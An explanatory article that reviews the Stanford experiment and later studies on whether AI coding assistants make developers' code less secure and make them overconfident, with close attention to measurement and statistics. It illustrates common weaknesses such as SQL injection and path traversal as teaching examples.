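# Overconfidence of developers in the security of code written with AI assistants

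## What is being measured when developers are called overconfident?

According to a well-known claim, developers who use an AI coding assistant write less secure code than developers who don't, and are more likely to believe that their code is secure.

The claim comes mainly from a Stanford University experiment described in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). Not all later experiments have supported it. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also comes from the word "overconfident", which combines a measurement of how secure the code is with a measurement of how secure developers believe it is.

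An AI coding assistant is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to continue the text it receives. The developer describes a function in plain words, or starts typing it, and the assistant proposes the code. In the Stanford experiment, participants typed requests into a separate panel and copied what they wanted into their own program. GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant, also completes lines inside the editor and answers questions in a chat window. A coding agent also edits files, runs programs and carries out several steps by itself.

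MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness that researchers use to classify vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit, with damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The experiments mostly measure something closer to weaknesses, because their raters read the code for known mistakes and do not normally confirm them by breaking into a running system.

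### Why working code can be insecure

A functional test feeds a program a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a web shop lets customers search their own orders by product. The developer builds the database query by joining strings:

`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'dana' AND product = '" + input + "'"`

If Dana types *lamp*, the database returns Dana's lamp orders. It does the same for *chair* and *desk*, and every test passes. Now Dana types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` and the database receives this:

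`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'dana' AND product = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'`

The quotation mark after *lamp* closes the string early, so the rest of the input becomes part of the command. SQL, the query language, groups AND before OR, and 'a'='a' is always true. The condition therefore holds for every row, and Dana sees every customer's orders.

This is SQL injection, number 89 in the catalogue. MITRE's *CWE-89* works through a query of the same shape and notes that it behaves correctly only while the input contains no single quotation mark. On database servers that accept several commands at once, a slightly different input can delete the whole table. The usual repair is a parameterized query: the program sends the command with a placeholder in it and passes the input separately, so that the database handles the input purely as data. For *lamp*, *chair* and *desk* the repaired program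 returns exactly what the broken one did, and a developer who judges the code by running it on such inputs has no way to tell them apart. (A tester might stumble on the defect by searching for *O'Reilly*. But that is luck, and the symptom would look like an ordinary bug.)

AI assistants do write code that works but is insecure. In a database task in Perry and colleagues' experiment, the assistant often produced a working query by joining strings. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, reports that assistants generally produce plausible, working code that lacks security measures unless the developer explicitly asks for them.

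### How a study scores the code

Functional tests are not enough to assess the security of code, so someone has to examine it separately. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) sorts the available methods into three groups. Human experts can rate the code, but this takes a lot of labour and requires a check that the experts agree. A language model can judge the code, but it may report errors that do not exist. A scanner can compare the source code with a fixed list of rules without running it (static analysis). This is fast and repeatable, but the scanner's results carry the bias of its rules, and it misses problems that depend on context.

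In the most relevant experiments, human raters judge the code using a rubric, a written rule for what counts as secure in each task. One of the Stanford tasks was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a permitted folder. Two well-known ways around this restriction are a path containing "..", which can lead out of the folder, and a symbolic link inside the folder that points outside it. Perry and colleagues rated a solution as secure if it blocked both, partially secure if it blocked one, and insecure if it blocked neither.

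Two raters then label each solution, and the study reports how well they agree, usually as Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people who labelled at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each rater marks half of the solutions as insecure, chance alone gives 50% agreement. If the raters actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the Stanford experiment, kappa for security ranged from 0.68 on the message-signing task to 0.88 on the restricted-folder task, and three of the researchers settled disagreements by majority. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had two reviewers mark each of a fixed set of mistakes as present or absent, and kappa was 0.97. High agreement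 means that the rubric is clear enough to apply consistently, but the rubric can still be wrong, since two raters with the same blind spot will miss the same problems.

A scanner can serve as a cross-check on the raters, but on some tasks an empty scanner report is very little evidence that the code is secure. Mousavi and colleagues tried a scanner with a reputation for precision, and it failed to find the relevant mistakes in code that sets up an encrypted connection. For their other task, which involved access to a Google account, they found that no suitable tool existed.

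Two further choices in the analysis can change the results for the same code. The first is whether to count "partially secure" programs as secure or insecure when there are only two categories. Perry and colleagues counted them as secure for the encryption and folder tasks and as insecure for the signing task and a task in the C language, because the severity of the mistakes differed. That is defensible, but another team could have grouped them differently. The second choice is whether to score programs that do not work. Mousavi and colleagues scored security only for programs that ran or nearly ran, and Egli and Balebako recommend a similar filter. This makes sense, because there is little point in asking whether a broken program is secure. But if the assistant helps more people to finish, the programs that pass the filter will include work by weaker programmers in the assisted group than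 in the control group (who work without the assistant), so the two sets of programs are no longer quite comparable.

### How a study records confidence

Self-assessed security is the developer's own rating of how secure the code is. For each task, the Stanford participants rated their agreement with "I think I solved this task securely". Mousavi and colleagues used almost the same statement, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

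Trust in the assistant, the belief that it produces good code, is different from confidence in the finished program. The Stanford survey measured trust with a separate item, which only the assisted group saw. A developer can easily have one without the other. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, interviewed developers who generally mistrusted assistants on security. Such a developer may still be quite sure of the finished program after reading, changing and running it. So distrust of the AI is not evidence against overconfidence, and a high trust score does not prove it.

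### Three claims that sound like one

With both measurements in hand, a study can support any of three claims:

- **Worse code:** the assistant makes code less secure.
- **Raised confidence:** the assistant makes developers surer that their code is secure.
- **Overconfidence:** developers are more confident than their code warrants.

The following numbers are invented. Each case has 100 developers in the control group and 100 with an AI assistant, and each developer answers yes or no to "my code is secure".

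| Case | Control: secure code | Control: answer "yes" | Assistant: secure code | Assistant: answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse code only | 80 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Raised confidence only | 70 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Overconfidence only | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| All three | 60 | 60 | 40 | 75 |

In the "worse code only" case, the assistant makes the code less secure, but the developers are still underconfident as a group: 50 say their code is secure, and 60 would be right to say so. In the "raised confidence only" case, the developers had been underrating their work, so the increase in confidence makes their judgment more accurate.

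"Overconfidence only" is the easiest case to misread. Twice as many developers say their code is secure as actually have secure code, but the same is true without the assistant. Researchers who used no control group would see only the 40 and the 80, and would probably attribute the gap to the assistant. The results of Mousavi and colleagues look most like this case, while the Stanford experiment reported the pattern in the last row.

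### Why the ratings cannot simply be subtracted

The table simplifies by putting belief and fact on the same scale, a number of developers out of 100, so that one can be subtracted from the other. Calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right, needs a common scale like this. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the standard example: people who believe they got 75% of the answers right, and did, are calibrated.

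Subtracting a vulnerability count from a five-point security rating does not give a meaningful measure of overconfidence. Suppose that developers rate their security at 3.8 on average and that their programs contain 1.4 vulnerabilities on average. The difference of 2.4 has no meaningful unit. The rating stops at five, the count has no upper limit, and a high rating indicates good security while a high count indicates the opposite. Nobody has established how many vulnerabilities correspond to "agree", or that the step from "neutral" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". People also use such scales differently. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an early observation that some people are nearly always fairly confident and others seldom are, and points out that "overconfident" has its usual meaning only if people use their ratings to report a probability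 of being right.

Researchers can measure a difference in confidence by comparing average ratings. If the assisted group averages 3.8 and the control group 3.2, the assistant has raised confidence, whatever a 3.8 means in absolute terms. To measure overconfidence, they have to choose a cutoff on the scale and count the developers on each side. Mousavi and colleagues treated "disagree" and "strongly disagree" as recognition that the code was insecure. On the encrypted-connection task, where no solution was fully secure, only one of the 22 developers with Copilot gave either answer. Seven of the other 21 chose "neutral", so the share who were overconfident is 95% if neutral answers count as overconfidence and 64% if only the 14 who claimed to have written secure code do.

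A stricter rubric also increases measured overconfidence. A developer who agrees that their code is "secure" may mean that it has no obvious hole, while the raters mean that it has none of the mistakes on their list. A cleaner design would give participants the raters' definition of "secure" and ask for the probability that their code meets it. Researchers could then compare those probabilities directly with the share of programs that were secure.

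### Calibration is not discrimination

A group of developers can be perfectly calibrated even when their answers carry no information about whose code is secure. Suppose 60 of 100 developers wrote secure code, and 60 answer yes when asked if they did. If these are the same 60 people, every answer is correct. But the total is also 60 if 36 of the 60 developers with secure code say yes and so do 24 of the 40 with insecure code. The group is still calibrated, but 60% say yes whether or not their code is secure.

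Discrimination is how well confidence separates secure code from insecure code, regardless of how high confidence is on average. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call discrimination "sensitivity" and over- or underconfidence "bias", and warn that researchers often conflate the two. The simplest measure of discrimination, described in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, is average confidence in right answers minus average confidence in wrong ones. For this measure, confidence and the vulnerability count don't have to be on the same scale. If developers who wrote secure programs average 4.2 in confidence and those who wrote insecure ones average 3.9, discrimination is 0.3 points.

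Discrimination is hard to measure in experiments with developers. Psychologists usually collect many judgments from each person, but a developer in these studies gives only two to five, which makes habits of answering hard to separate from insight into the code. A study in which nobody writes secure code cannot measure discrimination, because it has no secure code to compare with the insecure code. It can still find overconfidence, even in people who would have recognised secure code if they had written any.

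Discrimination matters most at sign-off, when a person approves a code change that others will rely on once it is merged or released. A survey answer has no consequences for the participant, and the Stanford participants knew that their jobs and grades did not depend on the study. A sign-off, however, affects people who may never read the code. An overconfident developer can still be a useful approver if they withhold approval mostly from insecure code, and being well calibrated is not enough to make an approver useful. How much an approval should reassure anyone depends on how often the approver passes secure code, how often they pass insecure code, and how much of the code was insecure to begin with.

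## What did the Stanford experiment find about code security and confidence?

Perry and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They published it at a computer security conference a year later and posted the last revision in December 2023. Some of the numbers changed between versions, and one change matters a lot for the statistics.

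### The participants and the tasks

The researchers recruited 54 people from two large American universities and four companies. After some quit or failed a short test of whether they could read a loop, 47 remained. Two thirds of them were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% wrote code professionally, and 87% were between 18 and 24 years old. The researchers randomly assigned people to the assisted group with two-to-one odds, partly to collect plenty of data on how people use an assistant. This put 33 people in the assisted group and 14 in the control group, which had no assistant. The groups had similar security training, since 10 of the 33 and 4 of the 14 had taken a security class, according to the participant list in the appendix. But only one person in the control group was not a student.

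The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex language model for code. Both groups could also search the web freely, so the experiment compares people who had an assistant and the web with people who had only the web.

Perry and colleagues told participants at the start that they would "solve a series of security-related programming problems", although only one task mentioned a security requirement. Participants had two hours and spent 11 to 14 minutes on most tasks, but 31 minutes on the one in C.

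The sixth of the six tasks, showing a user's input in a browser window, was too vague, and many participants simply called a pop-up box or printed to the console. The researchers dropped it after the study and analysed the other five. The table gives the share of each group whose answer was fully secure, with the percentages converted into numbers of people.

| Task | With the assistant (33 people) | Control group (14 people) |
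|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% (7 people) | 43% (6 people) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% (1 person) | 21% (3 people) |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% (4 people) | 29% (4 people) |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript and SQL) | 36% (12 people) | 50% (7 people) |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% (7 people) | 21% (3 people) |

The encryption and C figures come from Perry and colleagues' lecture slides on the study, and the rest come from the final paper. The control group gave secure answers more often than the assistant group on four tasks and equally often on the fifth. Secure answers were fairly rare in both groups, and even without the assistant, no more than half of the participants solved any given task securely.

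Each person in the control group accounts for seven percentage points. In the folder task, the count was four people in each group, so the percentages differ only because the groups are different sizes.

The percentages also count people whose answers the raters could not judge because the program was blank, did not run or used an unknown library. This particularly affects the signing task. In the detailed results of the first version, Perry and colleagues rated 64% of the signing answers in both groups as partially secure and none as insecure. Of the 14 control answers, three were fully secure and two had no security rating, while a third of the assisted answers had no rating. So people with the assistant were less likely to submit a fully secure answer, but no more likely to submit one with a known signing flaw.

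### From a prompt to an insecure answer

Participant 1004 was a graduate student who had programmed for 12 years and never taken a security class. On the folder task, the participant first asked the assistant for a function that takes a path and returns the file, and got a working one. The participant then added an instruction not to open files outside `/safedir`. The assistant wrote a function that refuses any path that does not start with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it as the answer.

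This check rejects `/etc/passwd` but accepts `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, because that path starts with `/safedir`. The ".." leads back out of the folder, so both paths lead to the same file. A secure program first canonicalizes the path, resolving every ".." and symbolic link to find the actual file, and then checks whether that file is in the folder. According to Perry and colleagues, the participants who got this right already knew about canonicalization or found it while searching the web. The researchers suspect that participants with the assistant searched less.

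Participant 1004 explicitly asked the AI assistant to meet the security requirement. The assistant produced something that looked like a security check, which is probably more reassuring than no check at all.

On the signing task the flaw was harder to see. The task required ECDSA signatures, each of which uses a secret number that must be unpredictable to others, because an attacker who can predict it can work out the signing key. More than 60% of the assisted group used a library with unsafe randomness, although the library's documentation has security warnings. Participant 1008, who had been programming for 44 years, got code from the assistant that lacked an import statement, used the error messages to identify the missing library, wrote tests, and submitted the answer when they passed. This was competent debugging, but the tests only checked whether the signing worked, and none of these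 steps required opening the documentation. In their lecture slides, Perry and colleagues say the control group did better partly because its members visited the documentation, while the assisted group relied on the assistant instead.

Encryption went wrong in two ways. When a participant gave the assistant the task more or less word for word, it returned a function that combines each character of the message with a character of the key, repeating the key as needed. The program correctly decrypts its own output, but the cipher is weak because anyone who knows part of the message can recover the corresponding part of the key. Other participants got code that used a real cipher but left out a necessary part. Participant 1010, who had 48 years of experience and had taken a security class, received code that encrypted the message properly but did not return the authentication tag, a short value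 that lets the recipient detect tampering. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary because the assistant's code left it out.

The C task gave no clear result. Codex often answered in JavaScript or Go, and many participants settled for an easier version of the problem, such as one without the commas, which left fewer opportunities for mistakes. In the table in the paper's first version, two of the three control answers counted as secure did not work, and neither did three of the seven assisted ones. Only assisted participants made the mistake of handling negative numbers by flipping the sign, which fails on the lowest value of a standard signed integer in C. The range is −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so that value has no positive counterpart. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* notes that an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues that used only C also found a small effect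 on security.

Two of the researchers watched the screen recordings and traced each mistake to its source. In the assisted group, 73% of participants had a symbolic-link mistake that came from the AI and 15% had one that did not; for SQL injection, the figures were 30% and 6%. For every type of mistake, the AI accounted for at least as many cases as other sources did. These figures show that the assistant supplied the insecure code, but not that the same people would have done better without it, since someone who copied a flawed path check might have written the same one alone. Addressing that requires a comparison with the control group, which had only 14 people.

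### How strong is the evidence for worse code?

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the assistant has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Among the individual comparisons, Perry and colleagues report significant differences for encryption and SQL, and for integer overflow in C (p < 0.02).

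Whether the differences in the other two tasks, signing and the folder task, are significant depends on the statistical test. In the first version of the paper, the researchers used a z-test and found significant differences for both. They later switched to Welch's t-test, which allows for groups with different sizes and spreads, and reported p = 0.1 for both.

A separate problem with the SQL result is that the paper's text uses an outdated figure for the control group. In the text, 36% of the assisted group wrote insecure answers, compared with 7% of the control group (p = 0.041). But the 7% is from 2022, and the results table in the final version gives 21%. That is three people instead of one, which fits with the drop in secure control answers from nine to seven between the versions. Comparing 36% with 21% on the original z-test gives a p-value of about 0.3, which is far from significant.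 Re-rating borderline answers is a normal part of this work, so the change need not mean that anyone acted improperly. But the result was never strong, because it disappears when two answers out of 47 change category.

Testing more tasks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an assistant has no effect, a test on one task at a threshold of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five independent tasks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Researchers usually correct for this by using a stricter threshold, in this case 0.05 divided by five, or 0.01.

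Perry and colleagues also used logistic regressions to estimate how the odds of a secure answer differed between people with and without the assistant, holding constant other factors such as whether they had taken a security class. For encryption, the effect of the assistant had p = 0.018, which would be significant in a single test but does not meet the threshold of 0.01 used for five tasks.

The pooled regression, which puts all five tasks together, avoids much of this problem because it asks a single question. Its answer was p = 0.056. In other words, if the assistant had no effect, about 56 experiments in 1,000 would still produce an estimate this far from zero, and the convention allows 50. It would be silly to treat 0.056 as proof that the assistant was harmless, since it represents almost exactly the same evidence as 0.049. It is some evidence of harm, from an experiment too small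 to settle the matter. (Pooling does not turn 47 people into 235, either. Five answers from one person tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than answers from five people.)

The regressions in the first version of the paper show how imprecise estimates from a sample of this size can be. For encryption, where the researchers counted partially secure answers as secure, the coefficient was −1.63 (standard error 0.82), which means that people with the assistant had about a fifth of the control group's odds of a secure answer. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one twenty-fifth of the control group's odds to nearly the same odds, so the data are compatible with a very large reduction or almost none.

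The regression failed for the signing task. Only four people in the experiment signed securely, and the estimated effect of not being a student was −23, with a standard error of 3,487. A regression gives extreme numbers like these when everybody in a category has the same outcome. Evidently none of the seven non-students wrote a secure signing function, so the model could keep lowering their estimated odds without fitting the data any worse.

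Perry and colleagues say in the abstract of the final paper that participants with an assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". They left out "significantly" in a 2023 workshop abstract, and that wording fits the statistics better.

### How confident were the participants?

On every task, participants with the AI assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. In the first version of their paper, Perry and colleagues reported the average ratings for secure and insecure answers separately, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

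| Task | Insecure answers, assistant | Insecure answers, control | Secure answers, assistant | Secure answers, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.50 | 2.00 | 3.11 | 3.43 |
| Signing | 3.43 | 3.11 | 5.00 | 3.33 |
| Folder | 3.94 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.40 |
| SQL | 2.71 | 2.00 | 3.42 | 2.88 |
| C | 3.75 | 2.80 | 3.38 | 3.00 |

Among people who gave insecure answers, those who had used the assistant were more confident on all five tasks. Among people who gave secure answers, assistant users were more confident on only three, and one of those three averages comes from a single person.

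Perry and colleagues highlight the encryption row. Control participants with insecure encryption averaged 2.0, so they tended to know that something was wrong with their code. Assisted participants with insecure encryption averaged 3.5, halfway between "neutral" and "agree". If partially secure answers are left out, this comparison seems to involve about 17 assisted participants and only two or three in the control group. Had one of those two or three been more confident, the gap would have been much smaller.

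If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a reasonable guess for a five-point scale, then the standard error of the difference between groups of 17 and three people is about 0.75 points. The 1.5-point gap, the largest of the five, is two standard errors, which is at the edge of statistical significance.

Besides sample size, this comparison has a selection problem. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups, but the comparison covers only those who wrote insecure code, who were not a random subset of each group. If the assistant leads some people to write insecure code when they would otherwise have written secure code, the insecure answers in the assisted group come partly from capable programmers, while those in the control group come mostly from people who struggled and knew it. The two sets of people would then differ in confidence even if the assistant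 had no effect on how anyone judges their own work.

Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem. For encryption, weighting each average by the number of people behind it gives a difference of roughly a third of a point between the assisted group and the control group. This is an estimate, because not everyone's rating can be matched to a category. The difference is still in the direction of the claim, but it is much smaller than the gap between 3.5 and 2.0.

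Perry and colleagues give no significance test for the confidence results in the main text or appendices. The best argument that the effect is real is that the assisted group was more confident on all five tasks. This would happen by luck only once in 32 times if each task were an independent coin toss, but the tasks aren't independent because the same 14 people supplied all the control ratings. If a few of them happened to be modest, the control average would be lower on every task.

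The table also shows that confidence tracked security less consistently in the assisted group. In the control group, people with secure answers were more confident than people with insecure answers on all five tasks, though only by 0.07 points on the folder task. In the assisted group this was true only of SQL and signing, and the signing result depends on the one person who succeeded. On the other three tasks, people with insecure answers were more confident. If that held up in a larger sample, it would matter more for sign-off than a general rise in confidence. But these differences rest on even fewer people than the comparison between groups, and nobody has tested them either.

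At least some assisted participants also seem to have handed in code they doubted. On the SQL task, those with insecure answers rated their confidence at 2.71 on average, which is below neutral. The task used JavaScript, which many participants hardly knew, and they copied more from the assistant on it than on any other task. Participant 23 wrote of the language, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did".

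### Trust in the assistant

On every task, assisted participants with secure answers rated the assistant lower for producing secure code than those with insecure answers did. In the final paper, Perry and colleagues report average ratings of 1.5 and 4.0 out of 5 for the folder task. They also highlight the signing task, where the averages were 1.0 and 3.44, but the 1.0 comes from the only assisted participant who signed securely. That participant distrusted the assistant but trusted their own code, rating the finished program 5 out of 5. The gaps were smaller for encryption (3.17 and 3.47) and SQL (3.0 and 3.6).

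Distrust may protect people, since somebody who doubts the assistant has a reason to look things up. But prior knowledge could also explain both the secure answers and the low trust. People who already know about path canonicalization will spot the flaw in the assistant's code, fix it, and report less trust in the assistant afterwards. In that case, telling an uninformed developer to be more sceptical would achieve little. Participants gave their ratings after doing the tasks, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

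### What did people with secure answers do differently?

Participants who wrote secure answers had mostly changed the code the assistant gave them. Perry and colleagues measured how much editing it would take to turn the assistant's closest output for each participant into their final answer. Of the secure answers, 87% needed significant edits. Insecure and partially secure answers ranged from nearly identical to the assistant's output to very different from it.

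Participants with security experience copied less from the assistant on some tasks. For encryption, they copied 9.2% of its outputs into their editor, compared with 22.4% for participants without such experience. For SQL, the figures were 6.7% and 25.3%. There was hardly any difference on the signing and folder tasks, which somewhat weakens the idea that experience makes people generally more careful with the assistant.

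Participants sent an average of 4.6 prompts per task. Those who wrote out what they wanted, supplied the first line of the function, or had the assistant write small helper functions tended to get more secure code. Participants often used the assistant's last output as the next prompt, but this was less common among prompts that led to secure answers. Participant 1036 did this repeatedly on the signing task. The first output used the library with the randomness problem, each later prompt included that mistake, and the participant kept assuming the library was suitable.

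Only 1% of prompts mentioned security or safety, which is surprisingly low given that the researchers had announced at the outset that the problems were security-related. These prompts seem to have come from two people. One was Participant 1031, who pasted in some C code under the comment "make this more secure".

The prompt analysis also covers temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At the default of 0, the model picks the most likely continuation, so the same prompt tends to produce the same code. Nearly half of the assisted participants never changed the setting. On the encryption task, 70% of those who kept the default wrote insecure answers, compared with 20% of those who changed it. The figures were 47% and 20% for the SQL task, and 81% and 50% for the folder task.

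Raising the temperature may have helped by showing people alternatives. However, participants chose whether to change it, and those who experiment with an unfamiliar setting are likely to differ from those who don't in many other ways. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that people who are more comfortable with programming tools might simply write more secure code. The same caution applies to the whole prompt analysis, which describes the habits of people who succeeded but doesn't show whether teaching those habits to others would help.

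Within the assisted group, people whose native language was not English were somewhat less likely to write secure encryption (p < 0.1), while the control group showed no such pattern. The difference deserves a follow-up, since an assistant that responds to the wording of a request might well put these people at a disadvantage. But with 33 people split by language and several tasks to check, it could easily be due to chance.

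### How far do the results carry?

The first limitation Perry and colleagues list is that most participants were students. Working developers may know more about security and have more reason to test their code, and their tools may be better adapted to their company's software. The researchers add that the assistant's position on the screen and its response time may have affected the results, and that detecting subtler effects would require a larger sample.

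Even the main effect needs a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one on the encryption task (21% secure against 43%) at the usual significance threshold, an experiment would need nearly 70 people in each group. At the stricter threshold for testing five tasks, it would need about 100. The Stanford study had groups of 33 and 14, so it was likely to miss real differences. The differences that did reach significance are likely to be exaggerated, because only large differences can be significant in a small sample.

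The experiment gives stronger evidence for less secure code than for overconfidence. The control group wrote secure answers more often on four of the five tasks, the pooled result narrowly misses statistical significance, and the recordings show how the assistant's mistakes ended up in participants' answers. It is reasonable to believe that this assistant, built on a 2022 model, made the code of these mostly inexperienced programmers somewhat less secure, but the size of the effect is unknown.

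Participants who used the AI assistant rated their insecure answers higher, on average, than the control group rated theirs, but the control group had 14 people and the researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance. The finding was worth reporting, but it does not establish that AI assistants in general make developers overconfident. Later experiments with other assistants and tasks have not even consistently found that using an assistant makes code less secure.

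## Why did other experiments find no loss of security?

Three other experiments compared code that people wrote with and without an AI assistant, and the assistant did not make the code clearly less secure in any of them. One of these appeared a few months before Perry and colleagues posted their paper. Only two of the three asked participants how secure they believed their code was, so the third provides no evidence about confidence.

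### A shopping list in C

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave students at New York University a programming assignment to do at home over two weeks. Of the 105 who signed up, 58 handed in code, 29 in each group. They had to build a shopping list as a linked list, in which each record holds an item's name, price and quantity, plus a pointer (a memory address) to the next record. This meant writing 11 functions, such as adding an item, swapping two items and saving the list to a file. Both groups could use the web.

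The assistant worked like GitHub Copilot. When a student paused, it suggested a few lines in grey, which the student could accept or ignore. It ran on code-cushman-001, which Perry and colleagues describe as less powerful than the Codex model in their own experiment.

The researchers chose C because programmers must manage memory themselves, and small mistakes in doing so can be serious. One function had to write an item's description into a block of memory with room for 100 characters. A second-year student accepted a suggestion that used `sprintf`, and the function passed the basic tests. But `sprintf` writes the whole text however long it is, so an item with a very long name would overwrite whatever lies after the block. The safe version, `snprintf`, takes a maximum length.

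Almost everyone made this mistake. In the versions of this function that passed the tests, the researchers counted 12 such overflows in 13 from the control group and 20 in 20 from the assisted group. If nearly everyone makes a mistake without help, an assistant can hardly raise the error rate. Sandoval (2026) himself warns in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that a high error rate in both groups can hide a difference between them.

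Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading and scoring the code together, without knowing which group it came from. Their main measure was the number of severe weaknesses per line of code, and they counted a weakness as severe if its type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. In functions that passed the tests, the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe weaknesses per line than the control group.

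### What the 10% margin means

An ordinary significance test may find no effect only because the experiment was small. Sandoval and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. The test starts from the assumption that the assistant raises the rate of severe weaknesses by more than some margin, and a low p-value is evidence against that assumption.

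The researchers set the margin at 10%. If the control group has 10 severe weaknesses per 100 lines, for example, the statistical test checks whether the data rule out a rate above 11 for the assisted group. The data ruled out such an increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04). For functions that passed the functional tests, p was 0.06, which narrowly misses the usual threshold, although the paper describes both results as significant.

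The assisted group's average was 22% lower, but the test still failed because students varied so much. Working backward from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval that runs, very roughly, from 60% fewer severe weaknesses per line to nearly 20% more.

Even where the test succeeded, the assistant might have raised the rate by 5%, so "no large increase" is a weaker claim than "no effect". The researchers acknowledge that whether 10% is a tolerable limit is a matter of judgment. They took the limit from medical practice because software security has no agreed one, and published their data so that others could try a different limit. The students' functions had about two severe weaknesses each, so a 10% increase would mean one extra weakness in every five functions.

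The result also depends on dividing the number of weaknesses by lines of code. If two functions each contain two weaknesses, but one is 10 lines long and the other 14, the longer one looks safer, though an attacker has just as many weaknesses to exploit. The assisted group wrote more code (281 lines on average, against 248), partly because they finished more functions.

Counting per function instead removes the assisted group's advantage. By the paper's totals, the control group had 2.09 severe weaknesses per compiling function and the assisted group had 2.21. For functions that passed the tests, the figures were 2.14 and 2.24. However, these totals don't match the rows above them. Adding up the rows gives 1.81 and 1.96 for compiling functions, and 2.13 and 2.11 for passing ones. About half of the gap for compiling functions arises because the assisted group finished more of the error-prone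 functions. After adjustment for this, the assisted group had about 4% more severe weaknesses than expected from the control group's rates. The difference is small on all of these counts, but which group did better depends on the denominator.

### Where the students' mistakes came from

The code that students in the assisted group wrote themselves had about as many weaknesses per line as the assistant's suggestions. The students wrote 60% of their code, and that part contained 63% of the group's 564 weaknesses. The assistant's suggestions, including ones that students had modified, made up 34% of the lines and contained 36% of the weaknesses.

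The assistant still influenced some mistakes. When a function receives an item's name, it should copy the text. If it stores only the text's address, the list may later point to memory that the program has released and reused. In the assisted group, 24 students had this bug in their final code, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion. The model also tended to repeat the bug once it was in the file. One student saw it in 69 suggestions, accepted five of them, and ended up with four copies of the bug.

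Use-after-free weaknesses were more common in the assisted group. In the function that updates an item, for example, the researchers counted 22 in 24 assisted functions and 10 in 14 control functions. The assistant may well have spread this mistake while helping students avoid others, which would leave the total little changed.

Sandoval and colleagues did not measure how secure participants thought their code was. Their exit questionnaire covered only participants' backgrounds, so the experiment provides no evidence for or against overconfidence.

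### Copilot on an easier and a harder problem

For *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024) recruited 25 people, including 19 graduate students and two professionals. Each solved two problems in C, one with Copilot and one without, and had an hour for each. The researchers varied the order and which problem came with Copilot. One problem was to write a sign-in function, and the other was to carry out transactions listed in a file and then rename the file. The researchers told participants, both aloud and in writing, to write secure code.

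Two raters checked each solution against a fixed list of weaknesses, 11 for the sign-in problem and 12 for the transactions. A solution's security score is the percentage of these weaknesses it avoids. The averages below come from the paper's counts and cover only solutions that compiled and passed a basic test.

| Problem | Weaknesses with Copilot | Weaknesses without Copilot | p-value for the scores |
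|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (easier) | 2.5 of 11 | 2.1 of 11 | 0.44 |
| Transactions (harder) | 5.2 of 12 | 6.0 of 12 | 0.36 |

The abstract says that Copilot "accompanies a more secure solution when tackling harder problems". This refers mainly to the median scores on the transactions problem, which were 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. That gap equals one and a half weaknesses, while the averages differ by less than one. In groups of 10 and eight people, a change in one person's score can move the median a lot. On the sign-in problem, both medians were 81.8.

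Neither difference is statistically significant, as the researchers acknowledge. They also hadn't planned to compare an easy problem with a hard one. Volunteers in a trial run found the transactions problem too difficult, and the researchers tried to fix this. When the difference in difficulty persisted, they analysed the two problems separately. Among the 17 people with valid solutions to both problems, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without it.

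Having each person work both with and without Copilot usually makes an experiment more sensitive, because people act as their own controls. This experiment lost much of that benefit because nobody solved the same problem twice, so the results for each problem compare different people. On the transactions, it could reliably detect only differences of about 25 points or more, equivalent to three of the 12 weaknesses.

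Asare and colleagues suggest that people facing the harder problem cared more about finding any solution than a secure one, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stayed the same. Consistent with this, participants edited 17% of the suggestions they accepted on the harder problem, compared with 22% on the easier one. But the researchers couldn't trace each weakness to its source from the recordings, so they couldn't check the explanation. The differences are also so small that they may not reflect a real effect.

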